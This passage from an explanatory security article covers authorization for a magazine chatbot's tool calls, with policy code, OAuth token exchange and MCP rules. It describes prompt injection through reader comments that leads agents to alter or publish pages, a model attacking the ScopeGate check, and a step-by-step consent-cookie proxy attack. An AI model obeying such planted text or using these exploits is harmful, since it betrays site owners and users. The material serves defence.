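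Adding a classifier doesn't help every model equally. In Anthropic's coding test, the probes cut the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4 for Opus 5. For Mythos 5, the success rate per attempt fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The increase may be due to chance, but developers should test a classifier with the model it will protect.

These layers can also block legitimate work. Zorz notes that models hardened by standard methods may learn to stop work whenever the data looks suspicious. A commenter could then prevent the editor from getting her summary by leaving an obvious attack under the article. That would be less serious than a missed attack, which could change the page.

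The harm a missed attack can do depends on the chatbot's tools. If the chatbot could only search published pages, the worst result would usually be a bad answer, and a good model with a classifier might be enough protection. With publish_page running on an administrator's account, a single failure could put the director's interview online.

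## Authorizing each tool call outside the model

The magazine's software runs every tool call the model proposes. It could instead check each call first and refuse any that the user isn't allowed to make. Security engineers call code that does this an enforcement point. Every tool call must pass through it, and a persuasive conversation doesn't change the result of the check. The magazine's dispatcher can serve as the enforcement point.

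In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, including least privilege and complete mediation, which apply directly to tool calls. Least privilege means that every program and user works with the fewest privileges the job needs. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, which requires a reliable way to identify who is behind each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because a user's authority may have changed since then.

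Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The argument for this is that mistakes are easier to notice. If a developer forgets a rule in a system that refuses by default, someone who should have access soon complains. If the system allows access by default, someone who shouldn't have access can get in, and the mistake may go unnoticed.

The magazine violates all three principles. The chatbot's account can change every page, the content API checks that account rather than the person asking, and any correctly formatted call runs.

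### Choosing which tools to offer

The simplest control is deciding which tools to expose to the model. OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guides, treats an overequipped model as a risk in its own right, called excessive agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners considered it a fast-growing threat and that it rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) traces it to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The magazine can use these causes to decide what to withhold from its chatbot.

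Excessive functionality means the model has functions its job doesn't require. In one of OWASP's examples, a developer wants the model to read documents and installs an extension that can also modify and delete them. In another, a developer tries an extension, switches to a different one, and leaves the first available. The magazine's anonymous visitors only need search_pages, so the software should offer them nothing else. Contributors also need copy_page and edit_page for their own drafts, but not publish_page.

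OWASP also advises against open-ended tools, such as one that runs any shell command. The WordPress adapter's general execute tool is similarly open-ended because it can run any public ability.

A tool has excessive permissions when the account it connects with can do more than the tool needs. OWASP's examples include a read-only tool whose database account can also update and delete records, and a tool meant to open one user's documents whose account can open everyone's. The magazine's search tool fits both descriptions. When a visitor uses it, it should connect with an account that can read published pages and do nothing else.

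Excessive autonomy means a high-impact action runs without anyone approving it. Until the magazine has an approval step, it could withhold publish_page even from editors, who would publish from the ordinary WordPress screen instead. This would be slightly less convenient, but no chat message could put a page online through that tool.

The model may still call a tool that is missing from the list it receives. A forged message in the conversation might mention publish_page, and the model might then call it. If the dispatcher looks up names in a single table of all four tools, the call will run. The dispatcher therefore needs to look up names in the same shortened list that the model received for that user.

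### Why a valid argument isn't a permission

Limiting which tools are exposed can't let the contributor edit her own drafts while keeping her from changing the museum article, because both edits use edit_page. Mellafe Zuvic calls this kind of limit "capability gating" and distinguishes it from per-call authorization, which determines whether a principal may make a particular call with particular argument values at that moment.

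Argument types can't authorize a tool call, though developers sometimes expect them to. The tool description requires page_id to be an integer, so the dispatcher rejects a call that supplies a word. But the museum article is page 482, the unpublished interview is page 517, and the contributor's own draft might be page 530, and all three numbers are valid integers. A stricter type, such as "the number of an existing page", would also accept all three. Permission depends on both the person and the page, and the type describes only the page number.

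In Mellafe Zuvic's payment example, a tool changes the account that receives a merchant's money. The attacker's account number has the same format as the merchant's, so a format check accepts both. If the software checks only the format, it leaves the authorization decision to the model.

### What three agent frameworks check by default

Many developers use an agent framework instead of writing their own dispatcher. The framework is a library that calls the model, reads its tool calls and runs the tools. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, of LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects models to the payment company Stripe. He looked at whether each one, by default, runs a deterministic check on a proposed call's argument values before the call has any effect. The check also had to fail closed, refusing the call if anything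 goes wrong.

None of the frameworks checks by default whether a tool call is authorized. LangChain's dispatcher finds the tool by name and runs it, usually after checking the form of the arguments. Developers can attach callbacks, functions that run at set points, but these don't act as a mandatory veto. They can also add a human approval step. LlamaIndex confirms that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex sends the model a message saying so but doesn't record a security event.

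Stripe's toolkit offers more control over which actions the model can take. The developer lists the permitted actions, and Stripe can issue a key limited to certain functions. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, customer and redirect address the model supplies.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap by connecting LangChain to a mock merchant system and giving it a tool call that replaced the payout account with an attacker's. LangChain ran the call. He wrote the model's output himself, so the test shows how the framework handles a bad call but doesn't measure how often a model produces one.

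He notes that the audit covers particular versions of the code and that later ones may differ. He couldn't inspect Stripe's remote MCP server and didn't test any live service. He doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability that belongs in the public catalogue. The frameworks leave the check to the developer, and a magazine that relies on the default dispatcher has the problem only if it exposes tools that make changes.

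The frameworks' developers can't be expected to know that this magazine's contributors may edit only their own drafts, but they could have the dispatcher refuse every tool that changes data until the application's developer supplies a rule for it. WordPress's Abilities API, with its built-in permission checks, comes closer to this.

### ScopeGate's decision procedure

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote an enforcement point, ScopeGate, which sits between the model and the tools. Its inputs are the proposed call, some trusted context from the surrounding software, and a policy written by the operator of the site. No language model takes part in the decision. In slightly simplified notation, the procedure is:

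```text
decide(call, context, policy):
1   if call.name is not in policy.tools:            DENY (scope)
2   rule = policy.tools[call.name]
3   for each (argument, allowed) in rule.allowedArgs:
4       if call.args[argument] is not in allowed:   DENY (authorization)
5   if rule.money:
6       amount = call.args[rule.amountField]
7       if not (amount is finite
                and 0 <= amount <= rule.ceiling):   DENY (money)
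8   if rule.sideEffecting and rule.needsIdempotency
       and context has no idempotency key:          DENY (idempotency)
9   ALLOW
10  on any error in lines 1-9:                      DENY (error)
```

Line 1 rejects any tool that the operator hasn't listed, including a misspelled variant of a listed one. Line 2 fetches the rule for the tool. Lines 3 and 4 check each argument that has a list of permitted values and reject the call if the argument's value isn't on that list. This check stops the payout change because the list contains only the merchant's own account.

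Lines 5 to 7 apply to tools that move money and require a finite amount between zero and a ceiling. Line 8 handles repeated calls with an idempotency key, a unique label for one request that lets the receiving system recognise a duplicate and perform the action only once. The key must come from the trusted context, so the model can't invent one. A call that passes all these tests runs at line 9. Line 10 makes the procedure fail closed, so an unexpected input that crashes a test results in a refusal.

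Line 7 is worded to avoid a bug in an earlier ScopeGate prototype. Computers represent some undefined numerical results with a special value called NaN, "not a number", and any comparison of size with NaN is false. A check that refuses payments greater than 500 would therefore let a payment of NaN through. Line 7 applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default by requiring the amount to be within the range, so NaN fails the test and the procedure refuses the payment.

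#### Results and gaps

Mellafe Zuvic's test suite contains 48 unauthorised calls disguised with, for example, changed capitals, invisible characters, lookalike letters from another alphabet, or a value of the wrong type. The suite exposed the NaN bug, and the repaired version allowed none of the 48. In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, 9 malformed ones and 2 harmless ones. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls and allowed the 2 harmless ones. It refused none of 10 legitimate calls from two other models.

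Mellafe Zuvic, who wrote both the suite and the control, acknowledges that the zeros are limited to these attacks. They are also less surprising than they look, because the list of permitted accounts in the payment tests had one member, and an attacker who can't change the list can do little except exploit bugs in the comparison. The results are good evidence that the comparison is sound, but they provide little evidence about whether an operator can write a correct policy for a site with hundreds of pages and several roles.

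The printed procedure would also need changes before it suited the magazine. It uses the context only to find an idempotency key, so an editor and an anonymous visitor would get the same answer unless the software loaded a different policy for each. It doesn't check arguments that have no list, so a contributor's call could set a draft's status to "published". Fixed lists of page numbers would go out of date whenever somebody started a draft.

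Checking calls individually also misses their combined effect. Tenable's travel agent, for instance, disclosed several customers' card details one reservation at a time. Surapani and colleagues list "aggregation bounds", or limits on the total effect of many calls, among the field's main unsolved problems.

### Who writes the rules

ScopeGate's operator writes every rule by hand. Such policies take expertise to write and rarely anticipate every task, so *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) derives its rules from permissions that services such as Gmail already publish. These services use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Each OAuth scope is a named permission that covers certain functions, such as reading calendar events.

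When the model has planned its tool calls, MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them. Write x_v = 1 if the set includes scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and let C_i be the scopes that permit planned call i. MiniScope solves

$$\min \sum_v \text{cost}(v)\,x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in C_i} x_v \geq 1 \ \text{ for every call } i$$

The solver penalizes each scope by the number of functions it permits, so it selects narrow scopes where possible. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope the model doesn't yet have. The user can approve it for one operation, for the session or permanently. MiniScope then checks every call against the approved scopes.

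This saves the operator time, but users have to spend some on approvals. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time, not counting those approvals. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of the time, depending on how cautious they were. Both the users and the requests were artificial, so real people may behave differently. The method also found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 functions when its advertised tools needed 32.

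The cost formula is only a rough measure of danger, because it scores a scope that allows one deletion lower than a scope that allows five harmless reads. There may also be more than one minimal set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its solution is unique.

A more serious limit for the magazine is that MiniScope doesn't examine argument values, so an editor who approves page editing for a session approves it for every page. Zhu and colleagues exclude attacks that call the same tool with different arguments. They also trust the user to make legitimate decisions, which works when people connect their own accounts, but a visitor to the magazine would readily approve the chatbot's use of the administrator account.

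Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the rules. It reads the user's request and produces a policy that names the permitted tools and argument values. As the task proceeds and new information arrives, the model may propose a revised policy. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a solver, which is an ordinary deterministic program, checks whether

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

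for the revised policy P′. If so, the revision only removes permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the revision adds at least one new call and needs approval.

On AgentDojo, a test set for indirect prompt injection, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The set-up was deliberately unfavourable because the software approved every expansion of the policy. The initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from the model's first reading of the request. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

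Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest, so the first policy has a trustworthy source. The magazine can't assume its visitors are honest. If a visitor asks the chatbot to publish page 517, a model writing a policy for that request may well permit publish_page on page 517. Progent lets the operator add fixed rules that take priority, and a fixed rule against publishing by visitors would stop the call. But when a fixed rule explicitly allows a call, Progent doesn't check the generated policy. To use both safeguards, the magazine would have to write its fixed rules as prohibitions, and if it forgot one, the generated policy would decide whether to allow the call.

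| | ScopeGate | MiniScope | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | the site's operator | scopes published by each service | a language model, plus the operator's fixed rules |
| Who can widen access | the operator | the user | the user or an automatic approver |
| Checks argument values | those with a list | no | yes |
| Main cost | writing and updating lists | 1–6% more running time; confirmations | extra model calls; approvals for 6% of updates |

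The magazine has four tools and a short set of rules that staff already know, so the developer can reasonably write the policy by hand. A company that connects a model to hundreds of functions would have a stronger reason to generate one automatically.

### A policy for the magazine

The magazine's policy depends on the person's role, the action, the page's owner and status, and the fields that the call would change. It can be a short piece of code:

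```python
STAFF = {"editor", "administrator"}
TEXT = {"title", "body"}

def own_draft(user, page):
    return (user.role == "contributor"
            and page.owner == user.id
            and page.status == "draft")

def may_read(user, page):
    return (page.status == "published"
            or user.role in STAFF
            or own_draft(user, page))

def may_create(user, status):
    return (user.role in STAFF | {"contributor"}
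            and status == "draft")

def allowed(user, call, page):
    in_charge = user.role in STAFF or own_draft(user, page)
    if call.tool == "edit_page":
        return in_charge and call.fields <= TEXT
    if call.tool == "copy_page":
        return (may_read(user, page)
                and may_create(user, call.new_status)
                and in_charge)
    if call.tool == "publish_page":
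        return user.role in STAFF
    return False
```

Each time the model proposes a call, the dispatcher gets the user's role from the login session and the page's owner and status from the database, so the model supplies only the call. The symbol <= means that every field the call would change must be in TEXT. Since search_pages has no single page to check in advance, the dispatcher runs the search for any user and removes the results that fail may_read.

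The last line blocks any tool that the policy doesn't list. The same default applies to page status. When a contributor submits a draft for review, its status becomes "pending" and she can no longer edit it through the chatbot, because her rule covers only drafts. The magazine may decide that this is too strict once she reports the problem.

TEXT leaves out the owner as well as the status. Otherwise, a reader's comment could get the editor's chatbot to make a contributor the owner of page 517, and the policy would treat the interview as her own draft and let her read it from then on. Mellafe Zuvic requires the policy to stay fixed throughout a conversation to prevent this kind of tampering. Taken literally, this requirement would conflict with Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered answers, for example if an administrator removed an account while its owner was chatting. The magazine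 can satisfy both by keeping the rules fixed and looking up the facts again each time, provided no chatbot tool can change the facts that the rules rely on.

#### Copying a page

Copying a page leaves the original unchanged, but it still requires permission both to read the source and to create a page at the destination. The policy therefore blocks a visitor who can read the museum article but can't create pages, and a contributor who can create drafts but can't read the unpublished interview. The in_charge condition adds the magazine's stricter rule that contributors may copy only their own drafts.

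A copy doesn't automatically have the same protection as the original. If copy_page gave new pages the status "published", copying the interview would put its text online without anyone calling publish_page. If it recorded the person who asked as the owner, a contributor who managed to copy the interview would pass every later check on her copy. The policy therefore checks the source page before copying it and requires every copy to start as a draft, which even an editor has to publish separately.

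#### Three calls through the policy

| Person | Proposed call | Facts from the session and database | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous visitor | copy_page on 517, new status "draft" | role: visitor; page: draft, owned by an editor | refused, because may_read is false |
| Contributor | edit_page on 530, changing body and status | role: contributor; page: her own draft | refused, because status isn't in TEXT |
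| Editor | edit_page on 482, changing body | role: editor; page: published | allowed |

The visitor's wording makes no difference, because his role comes from the login session. The dispatcher should return the same "page not found" message it gives for a nonexistent page number, so he can't use refusals to find out which drafts the magazine has.

The contributor's call would have succeeded if it had changed only the body. The dispatcher can return the name of the field that caused the refusal, and the model can propose the call again without that field. Progent provides this kind of feedback by default so that the model can continue with legitimate work.

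The editor's call could correct the opening date, as she asked, or replace the ticket link, as a commenter wanted. Both edits change the body of page 482, and the policy allows both.

### Where WordPress's own checks fit

WordPress can make part of this decision without a separate policy. The call `current_user_can( 'edit_post', 482 )` returns true if the current account may edit that page, taking the page's author and status into account. A chatbot plugin on the magazine's own server could use this check in the edit_page function. When an administrator changes somebody's role, the new permissions would then also apply to edits that person requests through the chatbot.

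The developer would still have to restrict which text fields an edit may touch, since this call doesn't, and add separate checks for copy_page, one for reading the source and one for creating the new page.

The check also fails if the tool runs as an administrator. The "current user" in current_user_can is the account that WordPress associates with the request. When the magazine's chatbot connects with its service credential, that account is the administrator's. The function then checks the administrator's permissions instead of the visitor's, and returns true for every page and every visitor. OWASP calls this a "generic high-privileged identity" and recommends running each action in the context of the specific user.

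A developer who keeps the shared account can use a related function, user_can, which takes the account to check as an argument. The dispatcher would pass it the user from the login session, and use the service credential to make the change only if that user has permission. Every tool needs this check. If one lacks it, WordPress will still allow the change, because the shared account is an administrator. With a credential tied to the user, WordPress could also block changes that user isn't allowed to make.

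### When the check itself has a bug

Code outside the model also contains mistakes. ScopeGate's prototype accepted NaN, AI Engine checked whether users were logged in but not what role they had, and Meta's recovery code failed to compare two email addresses. Such a bug can be worse than an unreliable model in one respect, because an attacker who finds it may succeed every time.

The same consistency makes the bug easier to fix. A developer can reproduce it, correct the line responsible, and add a test that fails if it returns. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended keeping protection code small and simple because normal use doesn't reveal its errors, so someone has to inspect it line by line. A person can do that with the magazine's policy in a few minutes, but nobody can inspect a language model that way. The objection is therefore a reason to keep the check short and test it, rather than leave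 the decision to the model.

Even a sound check can fail if it is applied to the wrong function, as a flaw in WordPress itself shows. The flaw involved WordPress's batch endpoint, an address to which a program can send several requests in one bundle. Wordfence's *WordPress Core 6.9* (2026) explains that WordPress could check a request against the rules for one function, then pass it to a different function that should have applied its own rules. An attacker could combine this with a second flaw, in the way WordPress builds database queries, to run code on a standard installation without logging in.

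WordPress released the fix on 17 July 2026 and, unusually, forced automatic updates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*. Security companies had seen attempts to exploit the flaws. Adam Kues of Searchlight Cyber, credited with the discovery, had a language model search WordPress's source code and build a working attack in about ten hours for roughly $25. Attackers can search a chatbot plugin's code just as cheaply. The magazine's policy wouldn't have blocked this attack, which went directly to WordPress rather than through the chatbot.

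An enforcement point must check the exact call that will run. The magazine could break this rule in several ordinary ways. A model can propose two calls in one reply, and the dispatcher might keep the calls in one list and the decisions in another. If an error removes an item from only one list, the approval for a harmless search could be attached to an edit. Or the model's output might contain page_id twice, with different numbers. If the checking code reads the first number and edit_page reads the second, the dispatcher will approve an edit to the contributor's draft but run an edit to the museum article.

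To prevent both errors, the dispatcher should read the model's output once, reject anything ambiguous, and store each call as a single object that no later code can alter. It should store the authorization decision with that object and use the object to run the tool, without rereading the model's output.

The page can also change between the check and the edit. Suppose an editor publishes the contributor's draft just after the dispatcher approves her call to edit it. The edit would then alter a public page, which she isn't allowed to do. The edit_page function can prevent this by having the database save the new text only if the page is still a draft and still belongs to her.

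## Whose credentials the tool call carries

Even if the magazine's dispatcher checks every call correctly, the content API can't repeat the check as long as every edit arrives under the same administrator account. A credential tied to the user would let the API run its own check.

### One edit under three credentials

When the editor asks to change "12 May" to "14 May" on page 482, the model generates the same edit_page call as before, and the dispatcher approves it. The function then attaches a credential to its request, and the developer has three main choices for which credential to use.

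The magazine currently uses the service credential, so the content API records the change under the administrator's account, whoever asked for it. The dispatcher could add the editor's name to the request, but the API couldn't verify it.

The function could instead attach the editor's full token, which carries all her permissions. The content API then applies those permissions, so a contributor's call for page 482 would fail even if a faulty dispatcher let it through. A plugin on the magazine's own server can get the same result without handling a token, by running the function as the logged-in user. But the API can't distinguish a change the editor made herself from one the chatbot made in her name. The token also lets the chatbot publish or delete other people's articles, even if the editor only wanted to correct a date, and an administrator's token would let it install plugins.

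A delegated credential is narrower. It identifies both the editor and the chatbot, permits an edit to page 482 only, and expires after a minute. The content API can reject it for page 517 or for a deletion, and can record that the chatbot made the change for the editor. The magazine needs extra software to issue the credential and to let the API check permissions for a single page.

| | Service credential | Editor's full token | Delegated credential |
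|---|---|---|---|
| Can the content API identify the user? | no | yes | yes |
| Can it tell that the chatbot made the call? | yes, if only the chatbot uses the account | no | yes |
| Contributor's call for page 482 with a faulty dispatcher | succeeds | fails | fails |
| What a thief could do with a copy | change any page until someone replaces it | anything the editor may do until it expires | edit page 482 for up to a minute |
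| Can the API tell whether she asked for the edit? | no | no | no |

### What the chatbot should hold for a visitor

An anonymous visitor has no account and so no editing permission to delegate. The chatbot needs no content credential to serve them, since it can fetch published pages the way the visitor's browser does. If the search function requires a key, a read-only key for published pages is enough.

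The software must not fall back to the administrator's account when a request has no user token. In AI Engine's first flaw, a request without a token similarly fell back to a weaker check. The magazine can rule out this mistake by keeping the administrator's credential out of the process that serves the public. It could run a public search service and a separate service, which requires a login, for the tools that change pages.

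### Trading one token for another

Token exchange is a standard way to obtain a delegated credential in OAuth. A program sends a token to an authorization server and receives a different token in return. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two kinds of result. With impersonation, the program holding the new token is indistinguishable from the user. With delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token normally identifies both parties.

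In the standard's example, a front-end server exchanges a user's token for one that is valid at a back-end service for one minute. The request below adapts this example to the magazine, adds an actor token and a scope, and leaves out the fields for each token's type.

```text
grant_type    = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token = (the editor's token)         whose authority the call will use
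actor_token   = (the chatbot's own token)    which program will make the call
audience      = magazine-content-api         where the new token will work
scope         = edit:482                     what it will allow
```

The authorization server checks both tokens and applies the magazine's policy, which should include whether this editor may edit page 482. It then returns a token whose contents might look like this:

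```json
{
  "sub": "editor-12",
  "act": { "sub": "magazine-chatbot" },
  "aud": "magazine-content-api",
  "scope": "edit:482",
  "exp": 1791374460
}
```

Here "sub" is the subject, "act" the acting party, "aud" the audience, and "exp" the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. None of this needs to be in the model's context, because the dispatcher can request the token after it approves the call, and edit_page can attach it.

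The scope "edit:482" is an invented example, since the standard lets each service define its own scopes. A program should request few scopes at a time, because if it requests two scopes for two services, it is requesting both scopes at both services. The authorization server should require the chatbot to prove its own identity. Otherwise, someone who stole the editor's token could exchange it for other tokens.

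An exchange happens once and doesn't link the two tokens afterwards. If an administrator cancels the editor's login, the delegated token may keep working until it expires, which is a good reason to make it expire after a minute.

The authorization server also decides whether to identify the acting party at all. McGuinness (2026) writes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types. The proposal is an individual draft that expires on 1 November 2026. A magazine that gets its chatbot and its content API from different companies therefore can't assume that the API will read the "act" field.

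### The MCP rules in force since July 2026

If the magazine put its tools on an MCP server, the protocol's rules would cover part of this. In the current specification, dated 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. When a web-based server supports it, the client (the part of the host application that talks to the server) must send a token with every request. The server must confirm that the authorization server issued the token for that MCP server.

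When a token's scopes are too narrow, the server can reply with the required scopes, and the client can request a new token. The client should request its earlier scopes along with the new ones so that it doesn't lose them. This saves the editor from repeated approvals, but the client accumulates permissions. If she publishes an article in the morning, the client may still have permission to publish when she asks for a summary of comments in the afternoon.

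The July revision removed sessions, so each request is now independent. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) suggests that a server that needs to remember something between calls should give the model a handle, which the model passes back as a tool argument. The server has to check that the handle for an unfinished edit belongs to the user identified by the token, or a visitor who guessed the handle could take over the edit.

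Requests must now also include the tool's name in a header, which lets a gateway in front of the server block some tools without reading the rest of the request. This still checks only tool names, so it does little to restrict WordPress's general execute tool.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists several other changes to authorization:

- Authorization servers should identify themselves in their responses, and clients must check any identity given before going further. This prevents a malicious authorization server from getting a client to send it a code or token that an honest one issued.
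- Clients must not reuse credentials from one authorization server with another.
- Dynamic client registration, which lets an unknown client sign itself up with an authorization server, is now deprecated. Its replacement is a metadata document, which the client publishes at a web address that also serves as its ID.

MCP's rules are a poor guide to what an installed server does. According to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, clients have been required since June 2025 to state which server a token is for, but developers still widely omit this. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, which found that over 40% offered tools with no authentication. All 119 of the OAuth-enabled servers that the researchers tested had at least one authentication flaw.

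### A proxy that remembers the wrong consent

Some MCP servers are proxies for another company's API. Suppose the magazine kept its pages on a hosting platform, and staff connected their desktop assistants to it through such a proxy. The platform identifies the proxy by one fixed client ID, whichever assistant is using it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can exploit this:

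1. The editor connects her assistant. The platform asks for her consent and stores a cookie in her browser, recording that she approved the proxy's client ID.
2. An attacker registers his own client with the proxy and gives his own web address as the place to send the result. He then sends the editor a link that starts an authorization request for his client.
3. She clicks the link. The platform finds the cookie, recognises the proxy's ID and skips the consent screen.
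4. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. He trades the code for a token and can now use the platform with the editor's permissions.

The editor approved her own assistant, but the platform recorded the approval as being for the proxy. Like Hardy's compiler, the proxy holds permission it received for one party's purpose, while another party chooses how to use it.

The specification requires the proxy to keep a list of the clients each user has approved, and to ask the user to approve any new client before sending the request on to the platform. The consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the result. The proxy must also reject any address that doesn't exactly match the registered one.

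The published attack depends on dynamic registration, so the deprecation of that method should gradually reduce the number of vulnerable proxies. But an attacker could presumably publish a metadata document for his own client, so a proxy that uses the newer method should still ask users to consent to each client.

### Why the server may not forward a token

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids an MCP server from sending the editor's token on to the content API, even though this might save work. The server must reject tokens that weren't meant for it and use a separate token for any API it calls. The ban isn't new, and the July list of changes doesn't alter it.

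Forwarding the MCP server's token to the content API would defeat the purpose of the token's audience restriction. If the API accepted tokens issued for the server, anyone who stole one could use it directly with the API and bypass the server's checks and message limits. The API's logs might also show the wrong program as the source of a request, which would make a bad edit harder to trace.

Token exchange is one way to get the separate token. But the ban on forwarding doesn't require the new token to carry the editor's permissions. An MCP server can check every incoming token, as the specification requires, and then call WordPress with an administrator account. It would comply with the ban, but the magazine would still have a confused deputy.

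### Handing a task to another agent

The number of credentials grows when the chatbot can pass work to a sub-agent, a second model with its own instructions and tools. Surapani and colleagues sort the parties into a hierarchy of five layers:

| Layer | Party | At the magazine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | human user | the editor |
| 1 | operator | the magazine, which chooses the tools and policies |
| 2 | orchestrator agent | the chatbot, which plans the task |
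| 3 | sub-agents | a link checker, for example |
| 4 | tool endpoints | the content API |

Authority starts with the human user, and the operator's policy can restrict it further. Each hand-over after that may only narrow it. If A₀ is the set of actions the user authorized and Aₙ is what the last agent in the chain may do, then

$$A_n \subseteq A_{n-1} \subseteq \dots \subseteq A_0$$

Suppose the magazine has a link checker that repairs broken links every night under an editor's account. An anonymous visitor asks the chatbot whether the links on the museum pages still work. Answering only requires reading the pages, and the chatbot holds no credential that can change them. The chatbot passes the question to the link checker, which reads page 482, follows the instruction in the reader's comment, and uses its own editing permission to replace the ticket link.

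Checking the chatbot's own content calls would not have stopped this, because the chatbot never proposed an edit. Under the narrowing rule, the link checker would receive a read-only credential derived from the visitor's request, so the edit would fail. It would still need permission to edit for its nightly repairs, so the software must record which authority each job uses, as Tymshare tried to do for its compiler. This is easier for the link checker, because the nightly repair and the visitor's question start as separate jobs.

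### A broker for hijacked agents

Dantuluri and Sundi assume the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything the model writes. They consider a system sound only if the agent still can't exceed the authority it was given. They built a simulated system in which every agent shared one broad token and the model decided what was allowed. It failed against all four of their threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent gaining extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent.

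They also examined common frameworks. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in limits on delegated authority. The July MCP specification did better, because it ties tokens to one server, but it has no rule that narrows permissions at each hand-over between agents. (The paper's two tables disagree about how far MCP covers key rotation, revocation and audit records, so its finer ratings deserve some caution.)

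The proposed remedy is a broker, written in about 160 lines of Python, that sits between the agents and the tools. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that covers only the subtask and works only for the agent that receives it. Revoking a token also cancels any tokens derived from it. The broker checks every tool call without consulting a model.

The broker blocked all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design, and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 with the shared token and an average of 1.5 with the broker. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

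The gap between 8,100 and 1.5 is largely a result of the set-up, since the shared token permitted everything and the broker's token permitted only a small task. The more useful result is that the broker's figure doesn't grow as the site adds pages and tools. The tests used no live model, and Dantuluri and Sundi haven't connected the broker to the frameworks they examined. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

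Their claim to have blocked the confused deputy also needs a qualification. They define it as an agent that is authorized to act but uses its authority for a purpose nobody intended. The broker can refuse only actions outside the token's limits, so the action it blocked must have been outside them. If the token allowed a hijacked chatbot to edit page 482, the chatbot could still change the ticket link there.

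### Where narrowing is not enough

*DelegateGuard* uses a similar design but also tracks the data that agents move. A trusted component turns the user's task into a grant, which lists who holds it, its purpose, the labels on the data it covers (such as "confidential"), the permitted operations, and the permitted sinks, which are the places data may go. It also limits how many more times agents may delegate. For labels L, operations O, sinks S and remaining depth d, a child grant c of a parent p must satisfy

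$$L_c \subseteq L_p,\quad O_c \subseteq O_p,\quad S_c \subseteq S_p,\quad d_c < d_p$$

and its purpose must be the same or narrower. A program outside the model checks each action against the grant. If the user cancels the task, every grant derived from it stops working, so a sub-agent that starts late can't act on it.

In one experiment, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B performed office tasks over several turns in 90 runs, half of which contained planted hostile instructions. Of the 45 attacked runs, 38 leaked data without protection and 9 did with DelegateGuard. With DelegateGuard, the model still completed all 45 ordinary tasks. All nine remaining leaks came from one task, code review, in which the agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read.

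A further test used 26 attacks, most of them designed to stay within granted authority. DelegateGuard and a fixed list of permitted sinks each let three leaks through. In ten other actions, an agent either sent the wrong data to a permitted sink or continued after the user had cancelled. The fixed list allowed all ten, while DelegateGuard allowed none.

The paper proves that the remaining leaks aren't a programming error. If a check ignores the content and amount of the data, and it allows a harmless message to a permitted sink that outsiders can see, it must also allow a secret message there with the same holder, purpose, label and operation, because it can't distinguish the two. When the researchers repeated the attacks on three more tasks with visible sinks, 36 of 84 got through, but none did when they treated every legitimate sink as internal.

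This limit matters more to a magazine than to most offices, because readers can see every published page. If the chatbot may edit page 482, a hijacked model could paste a paragraph of the unpublished interview into it. A label on the interview could stop this if the grant excluded that label and the label stayed attached to the text. In DelegateGuard's design, the systems that supply the data label it, but in the test with 26 attacks, the check relied on labels that the agent declared. An agent could therefore drop the label before sending the text.

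The paper recommends adding a check on content. The check the researchers tested caught every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate messages, so it needs rules about what the user may disclose. The original grant matters just as much. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside sink to it, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded while the monitor enforced the grant exactly as written.

### The same token for two edits

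A perfect user token prevents privilege escalation at the magazine's content API, but it doesn't show that the editor asked for the change.

Whether a permission to edit one page for one minute reflects what the editor asked for depends on how the software chose the page and the action. If the dispatcher requests a token for whatever call the model proposes, a call caused by a reader's comment will get a matching token. The software could issue a read-only token when the editor asks for a summary, but it would have to infer that limit from her words or from a choice she makes on the screen.

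A narrow token doesn't prevent an unrequested edit to the same page as the requested one. If the model reads the comment while correcting the opening date on page 482, the token lets it change the date, the ticket link, or both.

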